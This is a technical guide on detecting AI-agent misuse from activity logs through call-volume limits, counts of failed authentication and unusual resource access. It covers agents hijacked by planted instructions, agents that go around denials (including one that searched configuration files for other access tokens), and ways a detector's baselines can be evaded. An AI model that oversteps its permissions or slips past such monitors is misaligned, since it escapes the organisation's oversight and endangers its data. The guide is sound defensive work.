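# Detecting misuse of AI agents from their activity logs: call volume, failed authentication and unusual resource access

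## What an agent's activity log records and how a detector reads it

An AI agent is a language model that has access to tools, such as a mailbox, a file system or a database, and decides which to use. It works in a loop. The model writes a request that names a tool and gives the details ("open this file"), the surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next request. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, lists example uses such as looking up a customer's past purchases to recommend products, emailing a colleague and completing a payment on someone's behalf.

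Each of these requests is a tool call. The software that runs an agent can keep an activity log, which is a time-stamped record of every call, the identity behind it, the resource it accessed and how it ended. A session is all the logged calls from one run of the agent on one task.

Misuse means harmful or unauthorized activity through an agent, whether the cause is the agent's user, an outsider or the agent itself. An agent acts on the outside world through its tool calls, so misuse tends to leave entries in the log, and a detector is a program that searches for them. The simplest detectors are rules that a person writes to raise an alert when the log meets certain conditions. Common rules check for too many calls, clusters of failed or denied requests, and access to resources the agent does not normally use. Microsoft includes a version of each in Entra ID Protection, its service for monitoring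 agents' accounts. It calls them "sign-in spike" (which counts sign-ins rather than tool calls), "failed access attempt" and "unfamiliar resource access".

Companies are adopting agents faster than they are learning to supervise them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature model for governing them.

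### The fields of the log

The log below is an invented example in which an agent that processes invoices runs at night for an employee, M. Ortiz. The outcome codes are the ones web services use, where 200 means success. A 401 marks an authentication failure, where the service refuses a request because the caller did not prove its identity. A 403 marks an authorization denial, where the service has identified the caller but refuses the request because the caller lacks permission.

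| Line | Time | Agent | User | Tool | Resource | Outcome | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:03 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | read_mail | mail/m.ortiz/inbox | 200 | s-4471 |
| 2 | 02:14:04 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | read_file | finance/invoices/0917 | 200 | s-4471 |
| 3 | 02:14:06 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | query_db | finance/ledger | 200 | s-4471 |
| 4 | 02:14:07 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | read_mail | mail/m.ortiz/inbox | 200 | s-4471 |
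| 5 | 02:14:10 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | query_db | hr/salaries | 403 | s-4471 |
| 6 | 02:14:11 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | read_file | hr/contracts | 403 | s-4471 |
| 7 | 02:14:12 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | call_api | payroll-service | 401 | s-4471 |
| 8 | 02:14:14 | invoice-07 | m.ortiz | read_file | shared/hr-archive | 200 | s-4471 |

A rule about call volume needs only the time and the agent (or the session), and here it counts eight calls in eleven seconds. A rule about failures also uses the outcome column, and counts two denials and one authentication failure. A rule about unusual resources compares the agent and the resource with a baseline, the record of the agent's past activity. If invoice-07 has only ever opened finance files and a mailbox, the resources in lines 5 to 8 are all new to it. Line 8 is arguably the most worrying, because the agent did reach personnel material, and a rule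 that checks only for failures would treat it as an ordinary success.

None of the three rules needs the user or tool column to raise an alert, but whoever investigates the alert will want both.

The requirement for such fields predates agents. A US federal control for audit records, reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, requires the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity of everyone and everything involved. Agent logs do not always meet that standard. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name and an identifier for the call, and requires an error type if the call ended in an error. The arguments and result are optional because they may contain sensitive information, and the list of fields for a tool call has no entry for the user or the resource. The name of a file that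 an agent opened is usually in the arguments, so a team that keeps the defaults can count calls and errors but has very little data for detecting unusual resource access.

OpenTelemetry's agent conventions, which are still marked as in development, put the agent and conversation identifiers in the record of the agent's whole run. A detector therefore has to join that record to the individual calls before it can count anything per agent. The error field accepts many values, including timeouts and server faults, so a rule that counts failed authentication works only if the team records refused access separately from these other errors.

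Wang and colleagues found that logging systems commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but fewer record what the agent had permission to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for logs that also include the task a human approved, the scope and validity of the authorization, the access policy's decision, and the chain of delegation at the time of the call. The chain matters when agents give work to other agents. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agent A asks agent B to delete a file. A log that names only B would leave it unclear who is accountable.

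Privacy is a reason to log less detail. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests replacing arguments and outputs in the log with hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the content. A rule can use a hash to recognize that an agent has made exactly the same request before. But hashes don't show whether two different files are in the same folder. Resource rules often need that information, so the log would have to record the folder or some other category separately.

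Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed record activity from inside the agent's own software, where more context is available. A smaller group intercept traffic at a gateway or at the edge of the operating system. Interception catches activity that the agent's software never reports, but it takes extra work to establish which agent and task that activity belongs to. Wherever the log is recorded, the agent should not be able to alter it, since an attacker in control of the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a design in which the agents' environment can send events to an isolated, append-only store, but the agents cannot read or change existing entries.

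### Four sources of misuse

A user may direct the agent to do harm. The credentials are then valid, and the agent may well have permission for each call, so each log entry can look normal on its own. The misuse may still show in the amount or subject matter of the data requested, such as a whole customer table when the user's colleagues fetch single records. The pattern tends to begin with the first call of the session and recur when the same person uses other agents, so it is easier to see when the log is sorted by user.

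A hijacked agent follows instructions planted in content it reads, such as an email or a web page. Its session usually starts normally, but after a call brings in outside text, the calls that follow have little to do with the original task. If several agents working for unrelated users change in the same way after reading the same document, the document is the likely cause.

An agent can also exceed its task without anyone directing it to. This happens when it meets an obstacle, often a denied request, and tries another way to reach the same goal. The log typically shows the denial followed by attempts on the same or a neighbouring resource with a different tool or credential.

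An outsider who steals an agent's token, the string of characters that proves its identity to a service, can use it to call the service directly, even when the agent is idle. The service then logs calls under the agent's name that match no session in the log of the agent's own software. This mismatch is probably the best clue available, but an organisation can find it only if it also keeps logs at the services or the gateway. Refused requests can be another clue. Microsoft says its failed-access detection may indicate that an attacker is replaying an agent's token against a resource the token does not cover.

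These traces follow from how each kind of misuse works, and they overlap. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says that an outside attacker working through an agent might not behave very differently from a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He advises looking at what happened before and after the attempted access. In the invented log, the agent turns to salary data right after reading mail for a second time. This fits a hijacking, but it also fits an agent that found a payroll question in the inbox and went too far in trying to answer it. Ortiz may also have asked for the salaries. A stolen token is the least likely explanation, because the session opens with ordinary invoice work. To choose among the others, an investigator would have to read the email and Ortiz's instructions.

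### Known-bad rules and departures from normal

Two ways of writing a detector come from intrusion detection, the older practice of finding break-ins from computers' audit records. One describes bad behaviour in advance and treats everything else as normal. The other describes normal behaviour and treats everything else as suspect. (Older literature calls the first approach "misuse detection", a narrower sense of the word than the one above.)

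A known-bad rule is easy to explain and check, but it misses any misuse that nobody has written a rule for. Detecting departures from normal behavior can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless changes, such as an agent's first day on a new assignment, and misses misuse that resembles the agent's usual work. If misuse was already under way when the team collected the baseline, the detector will treat that misuse as normal too.

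Dorothy Denning's 1987 model of intrusion detection became the basis of many later systems. A system built on it keeps a historical profile of each user, matches every new audit record with the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports any anomaly. The model does not depend on a particular platform, security weakness or type of intrusion, and its outline still fits if the system profiles agents instead of users.

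Early systems mixed the two approaches. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, described a prototype at Los Alamos National Laboratory that summarized the activity of each user and of the whole network in weekly profiles, then compared the profiles with rules written by experts. It was meant to speed up work that security auditors had been doing by hand. Later research looked more closely at individual habits. In 2001 Schonlau and colleagues compared six statistical methods for spotting an impostor from the commands typed into a Unix shell, and their set of command histories became a benchmark. Commercial products now profile employees by the systems they open, their login patterns, data use and administrative actions.

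The three kinds of rule for agents include both known-bad rules and rules that look for departures from normal. "More than 20 authentication failures in five minutes", applied to every agent alike, is a known-bad rule. "Three times this agent's usual number of calls" is a departure from normal. A resource rule nearly always needs a baseline, unless it just lists resources no agent should access. Microsoft uses both types. Its spike and unfamiliar-resource detections compare an agent with its own past activity, and another detection looks for activity that matches known attack patterns.

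### Why profiles of people fit agents badly

Profiling employees works because most people keep regular hours, use a stable set of applications and connect from familiar places. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, explains why these assumptions fail for agents. It offers no measurements, and Exabeam has a commercial interest in the subject, but the differences it describes are easy to confirm from how agents work.

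Agents run at all hours, so activity at 3 a.m., which might be a warning sign in an employee's account, means little in an agent's. A single workflow can also touch dozens of services within seconds. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* similarly estimates that one agent can produce dozens of log records in seconds, with perhaps hundreds of harmless agents running at the same time. An activity threshold that would be generous for a person typing would trigger constant alerts if applied to agents. A weekly profile like NADIR's is too slow, because an agent can start and finish a harmful session long before the week ends.

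Unusual access is harder to detect when an agent works with all of a user's permissions. Users often ask an agent for a result and leave the steps to it, so it can open files that the user is entitled to see but has never opened. The log then shows no denial, and it is not obvious whether to compare the access with the user's history, which describes what a person does by hand, or with the agent's history, which mixes the work of everyone it serves. It may make more sense to compare it with that agent's past work for that user, though many such pairs will have too little history.

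Agents also change abruptly. A company may replace an agent's underlying model, or allow an agent that only retrieved information to start payments. The OpenTelemetry conventions include a field for the agent's version, so a team that records it can at least start a new baseline when it changes.

Of the habits learned from monitoring employees, checking which resources an account uses probably carries over best to agents, and checking working hours worst. As the TechRadar piece points out, a finance agent has good reason to open accounting systems and much less reason to open personnel or software-development systems. That holds whatever time the agent runs and however fast it works.

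### Right and wrong alerts

A detector either raises an alert on a session or does not, and the session is either misuse or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts here are invented and assume 1,000 sessions, 20 of which are misuse.

| | Misuse | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True positive: 15 | False positive: 49 |
| No alert | False negative: 5 | True negative: 931 |

Recall is the share of misuse cases that the detector flags, in this example 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-negative rate is the share of misuse cases it misses, 5 of 20, or 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, 15 of 64, or about 23%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are misuse, 2% here. When prevalence falls, precision falls too, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

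Many detectors, including trained ones, give each case a score and raise an alert if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless work. To compare such detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random misuse case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

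Microsoft lets an administrator mark an alert as a false positive or as a "benign true positive", which means the agent did behave unusually but did no harm. Under the definitions above, both are false positives because neither is misuse. A vendor that counts benign true positives as correct detections will report higher precision for the same alerts.

The rates also depend on whether one case is a call, a session, or an hour of one agent's activity. Suppose 500 agents run around the clock, each averaging 40 calls an hour. In a day they run for 12,000 agent-hours and make 480,000 calls. If nearly all of this activity is harmless, a rule with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 12 false alerts a day if it checks each agent once an hour, and about 480 if it checks every call.

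## Call volume: deciding how much activity is too much

A volume rule adds up some kind of activity over a time window and raises an alert if the total reaches a threshold. To write one, a team must decide what to count, whose activity to add together and how long the window should be. For example, a rule might raise an alert if any one agent makes 60 or more tool calls within 60 minutes. If N(a, t) is the number of calls agent a made in the 60 minutes up to time t, this rule raises an alert when N(a, t) ≥ 60.

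### What to count, and for whom

Calls are the easiest thing to count, but one call may read a single invoice while another exports the whole ledger. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) points out that similar numbers of tool calls can have very different running costs, depending on which tools the agent uses and how much data they return.

Counting bytes returned would distinguish reading the invoice from reading the ledger, provided the log records the size of each result, though not necessarily its contents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) released records of about 4,300 coding-agent sessions with the text removed and the character counts kept, which is enough for a rule based on result size.

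A team can also count how many different tools an agent used in, for example, its last 50 calls. Three tools made up more than 80% of the calls in Zhu and colleagues' data, so an agent that suddenly tries a dozen would probably stand out. But an agent with a command line can do almost anything through that one tool, so this count can miss misuse.

A rule could also use cost instead of the number of calls, but the two don't rise in proportion. An agent's model rereads the session's history at every step, which accounted for 59.5% of the estimated cost in the same data. Later calls therefore tend to cost more than early ones, so a cost rule will flag long sessions as well as busy ones.

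The count can cover an agent, a session, a user or a whole service. A per-session count resets with every run, so it works poorly for an agent that runs a short job every few minutes. AWS's *Viewing Insights events for trails with the console* describes a much broader count, in which AWS totals the calls made each minute to one operation across a customer's account in a region. If the total is unusual, AWS lists up to five identities associated with the change, which an investigator can use to trace the agent.

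### Fixed and sliding windows

Suppose an agent is idle all night except for 70 evenly spaced calls between 01:50 and 02:10. A rule with fixed hourly windows counts 35 calls before 02:00 and 35 after, so neither total reaches 60. A sliding window always covers the latest 60 minutes, and its count reaches 60 at about 02:07.

Overlapping windows are an approximation that takes less computation. Google Cloud's *Apply YARA-L 2.0 windowing logic*, a guide to the company's language for security rules, gives the example of 30-minute windows that start every three minutes, at 1:00, 1:03, 1:06 and so on. With that spacing, any burst of up to 27 minutes falls entirely inside at least one window.

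Fixed windows produce at most one alert per agent per window in Google Cloud's system, and they can detect a count of zero, which is useful if an agent's log unexpectedly stops. However, the system evaluates a fixed window only after it closes, so a daily rule may report a burst almost 24 hours late.

Harmless activity is also more likely to reach the threshold with a sliding window, which checks many overlapping hours instead of one. A team that sets its threshold on fixed hours and then switches to a sliding window should expect more false alerts. A shorter window can also catch bursts that an hourly one misses. Thirty calls in one minute would not trigger the 60-call rule, but they would trigger a second rule with a limit of 10 calls a minute.

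### Four ways to set the threshold

**A fixed threshold** is a number c that someone chooses, so T = c. The "rapid_fire" rule in KavachOS's *Anomaly detection* uses an hourly limit that the customer sets. Fixed thresholds need no baseline, but they work badly where normal activity varies widely. For this reason, *Detect security threats with anomaly detection rules* (Obey and Massey, 2021) recommends learning a separate threshold for each account in such cases.

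The threshold can be set at **a high quantile of the baseline**, such as T = Q(0.99), the value that 99% of past windows fall below. Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues asked roughly a dozen IT staff how they set limits, and the 99th percentile was a common target (*Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection*, 2009). It is appealing because it fixes the false-positive rate at about 1%, as long as future activity resembles the baseline.

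But a 1% false alert rate is high for a large fleet. The 500 agents in the earlier example run for 12,000 agent-hours a day, so they would produce 120 false alerts a day. Reducing that to about 24 would require setting the threshold at the 99.8th percentile, and a week of one agent's history contains only 168 hourly counts, far too few to estimate that percentile.

One way to set the threshold is to add k standard deviations to the baseline's mean: T = m + k × s, where m is the mean, s is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the counts spread around the mean) and k is often 3. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of them will exceed the threshold when k is 3.

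A **moving-average threshold** is T = c × m, where m is the average call count over a recent period and c is a multiple such as 3. AWS compares each minute's calls with an average over roughly the previous seven days. Other systems update the average with every new count x, using m(new) = λx + (1 − λ) × m(old), where λ is between 0 and 1 and a larger λ gives recent activity more weight.

A moving average adapts to sustained misuse as well as to harmless growth. Suppose an agent's volume jumps from 40 calls an hour to 130 and stays there. The alert threshold, three times the seven-day average, is 120 at first, so the jump raises an alert. After one full day the average is about 53 and the threshold is 159, so the alerts stop even though the agent is still more than three times as busy as the week before. Obey and Massey describe similar behaviour in Datadog's monitoring product, where an anomaly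 that outlasts a set period, such as 24 hours, becomes the new baseline. Adding a fixed ceiling, or freezing the baseline until someone has reviewed the alert, would keep the alert active.

These methods are common in operations work. *CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 75.5% of the tools that practitioners used to find anomalies in logs relied on hand-written rules. The paper's examples of rules include flagging more than 50 error entries in a minute, or a count more than three times, or three standard deviations, above a seasonal baseline. These rules are meant to detect software faults rather than misuse, but they use the same arithmetic.

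Agent traffic can also be seasonal. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 11.7 million requests to the models behind a large agent platform and found that traffic on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of its daytime level. Tasks that people started followed the working day, while automated tasks were spread more evenly. An agent that mostly runs tasks that people start may therefore need separate daytime and night-time thresholds.

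### How one burst spoils a baseline

The standard deviation is sensitive to outliers, so one burst of calls in an agent's history can raise an alert threshold based on it enough to hide later bursts. For example, an agent might have these ten hourly counts: 38, 41, 36, 44, 40, 39, 42, 37, 43 and 40. If the last hour had contained 400 calls instead of 40, the standard deviation would have risen from under 3 to over 100.

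| | Ordinary baseline | Baseline with the burst |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 76 |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 113.9 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 47.7 | 417.6 |
| Median | 40 | 40.5 |
| Median absolute deviation ÷ 0.6745 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Median + 3 × the line above | 48.9 | 51.6 |

With the burst in the baseline, the threshold based on the mean rises to 418, so a second burst of 400 calls wouldn't trigger an alert. A bigger burst in the baseline would also have stayed below the threshold, because none of ten values can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from their mean. Leys (2013) warned researchers against the three-standard-deviation rule because extreme values distort both the mean and the standard deviation.

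The lower half of the table uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead, which is the median distance of the baseline counts from their own median. The threshold is T = median + k × MAD / 0.6745. One extreme hour moves either median very little, however high its count, so the threshold rises by only about three calls.

*The Detection Engineering Baseline* (brandontlyons) explains that the constant 0.6745 puts the median absolute deviation (MAD) on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data are normal. The post uses the MAD to look for outliers in a security baseline with one planted bulk download, and it flags only that download. *How to Classify, Detect, and Manage Univariate and Multivariate Outliers* (Leys, 2019) also recommends the MAD for data with a single variable.

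The MAD works poorly for agents that are mostly idle. If more than half of the hourly counts are zero, the median and the MAD are both zero, so a single call raises an alert. A minimum threshold fixes this. The MAD also flags a legitimate one-hour nightly batch job as an outlier every time it runs. A separate baseline for that hour would help.

### How many false alerts a fleet produces

The simplest model of call volume is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Under this model, an agent that averages 40 calls an hour makes exactly n calls in an hour with probability e^(−40) × 40^n / n!, and the probability of 60 or more calls is about 0.19%. With 12,000 agent-hours a day, an alert set at 60 calls would produce about 23 false alerts a day, which one analyst could probably check.

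The Poisson model also fixes how much the counts vary. Its standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here about 6.3, so 60 calls is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the mean is still 40 but the standard deviation is 20, then 60 calls is only one standard deviation above the mean. Under a negative binomial distribution, which is often used for counts that vary more than a Poisson model allows, an agent reaches 60 calls in about 16% of hours. The same rule then produces roughly 1,900 false alerts a day instead of 23. To return to 23, the team would have to raise the threshold to about 122 calls, and an agent could then triple its usual volume without triggering an alert.

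Real agents look much more like the second case. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded averaged 101.4 tool calls, but the median was 25 and the busiest 1% made 1,438 or more. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with that mean, only 1% of sessions would exceed about 125 calls. The sample came from 43 developers' own work and mixes short questions with long projects, so it overstates how much one agent on one kind of task would vary. But the much larger platform that Zheng and colleagues studied had a similar pattern. Half of its sessions made two model requests or fewer, and the busiest 5% made 56.1% of all requests.

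Once an agent starts a task, each result prompts the next call, so the calls are not independent. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the median time between the starts of successive requests in an automatic tool loop was 8.29 seconds. At that pace, an agent would make about 430 requests in an hour, and 40 requests would take less than six minutes. An average of 40 requests an hour therefore likely means a few busy minutes in some hours and almost no activity in others.

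Counting how often past hours would have reached a proposed threshold is safer than trusting a formula. The number of alerts can also show whether the model fits the data. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a way to choose thresholds in advance so that the number of alerts stays manageable, and tests it on about 2,500 detectors that scored more than 1.5 million events. In a second test, on network data, the method could not hold the alert rate to its target, which showed that the assumed distribution was a poor fit. A team that expects 23 alerts and gets 1,900 should check its model for a similar problem before suspecting its agents of misuse.

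### One limit, a limit per agent or a limit per group

Normal call volume varies widely between agents, so a single limit is easy to manage but won't suit them all. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) compared several Microsoft 365 services in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*. The median number of model calls per session was 13 for a research agent and 3 for a chat assistant, and the 99th percentiles were 160 and 52. A limit that suits the research agent would rarely catch unusual activity in the assistant.

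The best evidence on this choice comes from office computers. Barman and colleagues recorded the network traffic of 350 machines at a large company for five weeks and counted events such as new connections in 15-minute windows. The 99th-percentile limit for one kind of connection ranged from about 50 on the quietest machines to 7,000 on the busiest. The researchers then compared 99th-percentile limits with limits chosen to balance false alarms against missed attacks, setting each from one week's data and counting its false alarms the next week.

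| Average false alarms per week | One limit for all | A limit per machine | A limit per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | 1,594 | 892 | 482 |
| Balance of false alarms and misses | 3,536 | 1,194 | 2,328 |

A single limit for all machines did worst with both methods. Group limits produced the fewest alarms with one method but nearly twice as many as individual machine limits with the other, so it is less clear which of those two is better. The limits also went out of date quickly, and a limit set at one week's 99th percentile did not always give a 1% false-positive rate the next week.

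The researchers also added recorded traffic from a real infection to every machine's data. Under the single limit, false-positive rates differed between machines by several orders of magnitude. Individual limits brought the rate to around 1% on most machines, but the share of infected windows they detected varied widely, mostly between 30% and 70%.

Grouping similar agents is probably the best way to start setting limits. A new agent has no history, but it can use the limit set for others that do the same job, and pooling their logs provides many more hours of data for the baseline. Barman and colleagues found no natural clusters among their users and had to divide them by volume. Agents have more obvious labels, such as their task, tools and software. In *TraceDance* (2026), sessions averaged 52.4 tool calls for the coding agent Claude Code and 22.2 for OpenClaw, a personal assistant.

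Labels alone aren't enough to set a limit, though. The *TraceDance* average for Claude Code is about half the average that Zhu and colleagues found for a mixture of Claude Code and a similar product, so a company shouldn't copy a limit from published figures, even figures for the same product. Agents that are much busier than their group need their own limits, because they would otherwise raise the limit for the rest of the group.

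### Four hard cases

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 20,000 files to a new storage system overnight. Any sensible volume rule will raise a false alert. The company can prepare by raising the agent's limit for the file-transfer tool that night, with an expiry time, and by excluding that night from the baseline afterwards. Switching the rule off for the agent would be riskier, because a hijacking during the migration would then go unnoticed.

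High call volume can come from a harmless retry loop, in which the agent sends a faulty request, gets an error and sends the same request again, perhaps hundreds of times. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) lists inefficient retrying among the common reasons agents fail, and its tests give agents explicit budgets for calls and retries. To tell a loop from a bulk download, a rule can count distinct requests as well as total calls. Five hundred identical calls suggest a fault, while 500 calls for different customer records deserve a closer look. The loop may still be worth fixing because it costs money.

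Volume rules almost never catch a single harmful call. In the invented log of the invoice agent, the successful read of the personnel archive was one of eight calls, far below a limit of 60. Lowering the limit enough to catch that session would flag nearly every session. A byte count may help if the call returns a lot of data, but it won't catch a read of a short password file or a command that deletes a database. Catching those calls requires knowing what the agent accessed.

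A per-agent threshold, however carefully set, can't show total activity when calls are divided among many agents. If 20 agents each make 50 calls an hour to the same customer database, the database receives 1,000 calls an hour, but no agent reaches 60. This can happen innocently when one agent hands parts of a job to others. A separate count for each resource or user can show the total, although a busy shared database will need its own high threshold.

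### Alerts and rate limits

A rate limit uses the same kind of count as a volume rule, but it refuses or delays any call beyond the permitted number, whether or not anything is wrong, while an alert leaves the agent running and notifies someone to investigate. Microsoft's service for agents separates detection from blocking. Its sign-in spike detection runs offline and marks an agent as risky, and an administrator needs a separate access policy to block risky agents.

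A false positive from a rate limit interrupts legitimate work. If the company with 500 agents turned its 60-call alert into a rate limit, it would interrupt harmless work about 23 times a day under the Poisson model and about 1,900 times a day with burstier agents. The overnight migration would stop after 59 or 60 files. A rate limit therefore usually belongs well above the alert threshold, at a level where the possible damage or expense justifies stopping legitimate work. Unlike an alert, it works immediately even when nobody is reading alerts.

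Rate limits and alerts can interfere with each other. If a rate limit stops an agent at 100 calls an hour and the log records only completed calls, an alert with a threshold of 120 can never trigger. The log should include refused calls with their own outcome code (web services commonly use 429), so the team can see how far over the limit the agent tried to go.

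## Repeated authentication failures and denied requests

Services refuse calls that exceed a rate limit, and they also refuse calls when the caller fails authentication or lacks permission for the request. Security teams were counting authentication and permission failures long before agents existed, mostly to catch people guessing passwords. The detection rules they used need some adjustment for agents.

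### What a 401 and a 403 suggest

Both codes mark a refusal, but with a 403 the caller's credentials were valid, as MDN's *401 Unauthorized* notes.

An authentication failure (401) is mainly evidence about the credential. An agent's software normally stores a token and sends it unchanged, so the failure is unlikely to be a typing mistake, as it might be with a person's password. Most likely, the token has expired or the agent never had one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a 401 in its normal sequence. The agent's software sends a first request without a token, and the server's 401 response includes information on where to get one.

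An authorization denial (403) reveals more about an agent's aim than an authentication failure does. When an invoice agent is denied access to the salary database, the service has identified the agent and the log shows which resource it requested. The request may be the first sign that the agent has been hijacked or is going beyond its task, but it may also be a benign check of what is permitted.

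A stolen token can produce either a 401 or a 403 response, so a team looking for replayed tokens should search for both. Servers that follow the Model Context Protocol must reject a token issued for a different server, and they answer an invalid token with a 401. Microsoft defines its failed-access detection by missing authorization, which normally produces a 403.

The identity logged with a 401 is also less reliable, because the caller has not proved who it is. Someone could send bad tokens in an agent's name, and a rule that counts failures per agent would wrongly attribute those failures to the agent.

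The codes do not cover every refusal. An older version of the web standard, quoted in WebFX's *What Is a 403 Status Code?*, lets a server return 404 ("not found") to hide that a forbidden resource exists. It also allows a 403 for reasons unrelated to credentials. Tools that run on the agent's own machine may return no web code at all. It therefore helps if the log records the reason for each refusal as well as the code. In the example in MDN's *403 Forbidden*, the server's response includes the reason that deleting users requires the "admin" role, which is more useful to an investigator than the code alone.

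### Counting failures

The simplest rule counts failures by one identity. If F(a, t) is the number of failures by agent a in the five minutes up to time t, the rule raises an alert when F(a, t) ≥ T, where T might be 5 or 20. The window can be fixed or sliding, as with call volume. This rule suits password guessing, in which an attacker tries many passwords on one account. *Brute Force*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, recommends looking for a series of failures against the same or similar accounts from one or more addresses.

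In password spraying, by contrast, the attacker tries one common password on many accounts, so no single account has many failures. A rule can detect this by grouping failures by target and counting the different identities that failed at each one. For agents, the rule might raise an alert if ten different agents are denied access to one folder within ten minutes. This could happen if all ten had read the same planted document, or if an administrator had removed a permission by mistake, so the first thing to check is whether anyone has just changed the folder's settings.

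A ratio rule divides failures by all attempts. It is useful against credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries a long list of leaked usernames and passwords, most of which fail. The usual version for agents divides denied calls (d) by all calls (n), giving R = d / n. This adjusts for how busy an agent is, since 20 denials are 40% of 50 calls but 0.4% of 5,000.

The last common rule flags a run of failures followed by a success, which may mean that a guess worked. The detector keeps a counter c, adds one at each failure, and raises an alert at the next success if c has reached a threshold such as 3. It then resets c to zero. MITRE ATT&CK includes this pattern in its detection advice. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, which covers AI agents' accounts as well as people's, lists multiple failed logins followed by successful data retrieval as a possible sign of unauthorized access.

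These rules can treat the same session differently, as the invented log of the invoice agent shows. Lines 5 to 7 are refusals, and line 8 is the successful read of the personnel archive. A count with a threshold of 5 raises no alert because there are only three failures, and the rule for many identities raises none because there is only one agent. The ratio rule could catch the session because the failure ratio is 3 in 8, or 37.5%. The rule for consecutive failures followed by a success could also catch it.

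An agent may also gain access after far fewer failures than a password guesser. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, searched its settings and configuration files for other access tokens. A log of that session might contain one failure and a long list of successful file reads. For agents, it seems better to look for a success with a different credential after even one failure. The log then has to identify the credential the agent used on each call, ideally by a fingerprint, since storing the token itself would create a new risk.

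### Official limits on failed attempts

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current rules from the US standards agency, require services to disable a login method after no more than 100 consecutive failures on one account. The rule covers passwords and several other login methods, and agencies may choose a lower limit. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account. With a six-digit code, 100 guesses have roughly a 0.01% chance of success.

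The guidelines also let services impose increasingly long waits between attempts, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. After a successful login, the service should disregard the earlier failures. That makes sense for a lockout counter, but the failures should stay in the activity log, because a rule that looks for failures followed by a success cannot work without them.

A separate NIST requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, lets each organisation set the number of failed logins allowed and the period over which they are counted. According to the requirement, automatic lockouts are usually temporary because they can cause denial of service. The same risk applies to agents, because anyone who could trigger a lockout by sending bad tokens could stop a company's agents from working.

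The limit of 100 would make a poor alert threshold for agents. It protects secrets that someone might guess, and nobody is likely to guess a long random token even in a million attempts. An agent that fails 100 times in a row more likely has a broken credential. It would take about 14 minutes to reach 100 failures at the pace Zheng and colleagues measured for automatic tool loops, one request every 8.29 seconds. A team would do better to base the threshold on how often its own agents normally fail.

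### A published rule set for agents

KavachOS, whose hourly call limit came up earlier, publishes a compact set of rules written specifically for agents.

| Rule | Severity | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| privilege_escalation | Critical | A refusal whose logged reason points to missing permissions or uses a word such as "escalation" |
| high_denial_rate | Warning | Denials exceed 20% of recent calls |
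| rapid_fire | Warning | More calls in the last hour than a set limit, 100 by default |
| unusual_resource_access | Info | Any use of a resource that the agent's permissions do not explicitly cover, including successful use |
| off_hours_activity | Info | Activity at a time when the agent is not supposed to run, if the customer has set permitted hours |

The customer can change the 20% and 100 figures. A scan covers the previous 24 hours by default and runs only when the customer's software requests it, so a team that scans once a day may learn of a problem a day late. KavachOS gives no false-positive or false-negative rates. The rule set is a useful design example, but there is no published evidence of how well it works.

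In the invented log, two of the eight calls (25%) ended in an authorization denial, which is enough to trigger the denial-rate warning. The same two denials would probably also count as privilege escalation and be labeled "critical". The successful read of the personnel archive would be labeled "info" if the agent had no explicit permission for it, and would not appear at all if it did. The two failed requests would therefore rank above the one that reached the data. None of the five rules counts authentication failures separately, so a team would need to add its own rule for them.

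The documentation also includes sample code that counts an agent's permission denials over the past hour and revokes the agent if there are three or more. That threshold is very low for a busy agent. Suppose an agent makes 40 calls an hour and services normally deny 5% of them for lack of permission. If the denials are independent, the agent will have at least three denials in about 32% of hours, and the code will have about a 96% chance of revoking it within eight hours.

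KavachOS presents this as a way to pause an agent during an investigation, but also warns that revocation is permanent. For a temporary suspension, it recommends creating a new agent with the same configuration. The new agent would presumably have a new identifier, so any baseline tied to the old one would have to start again.

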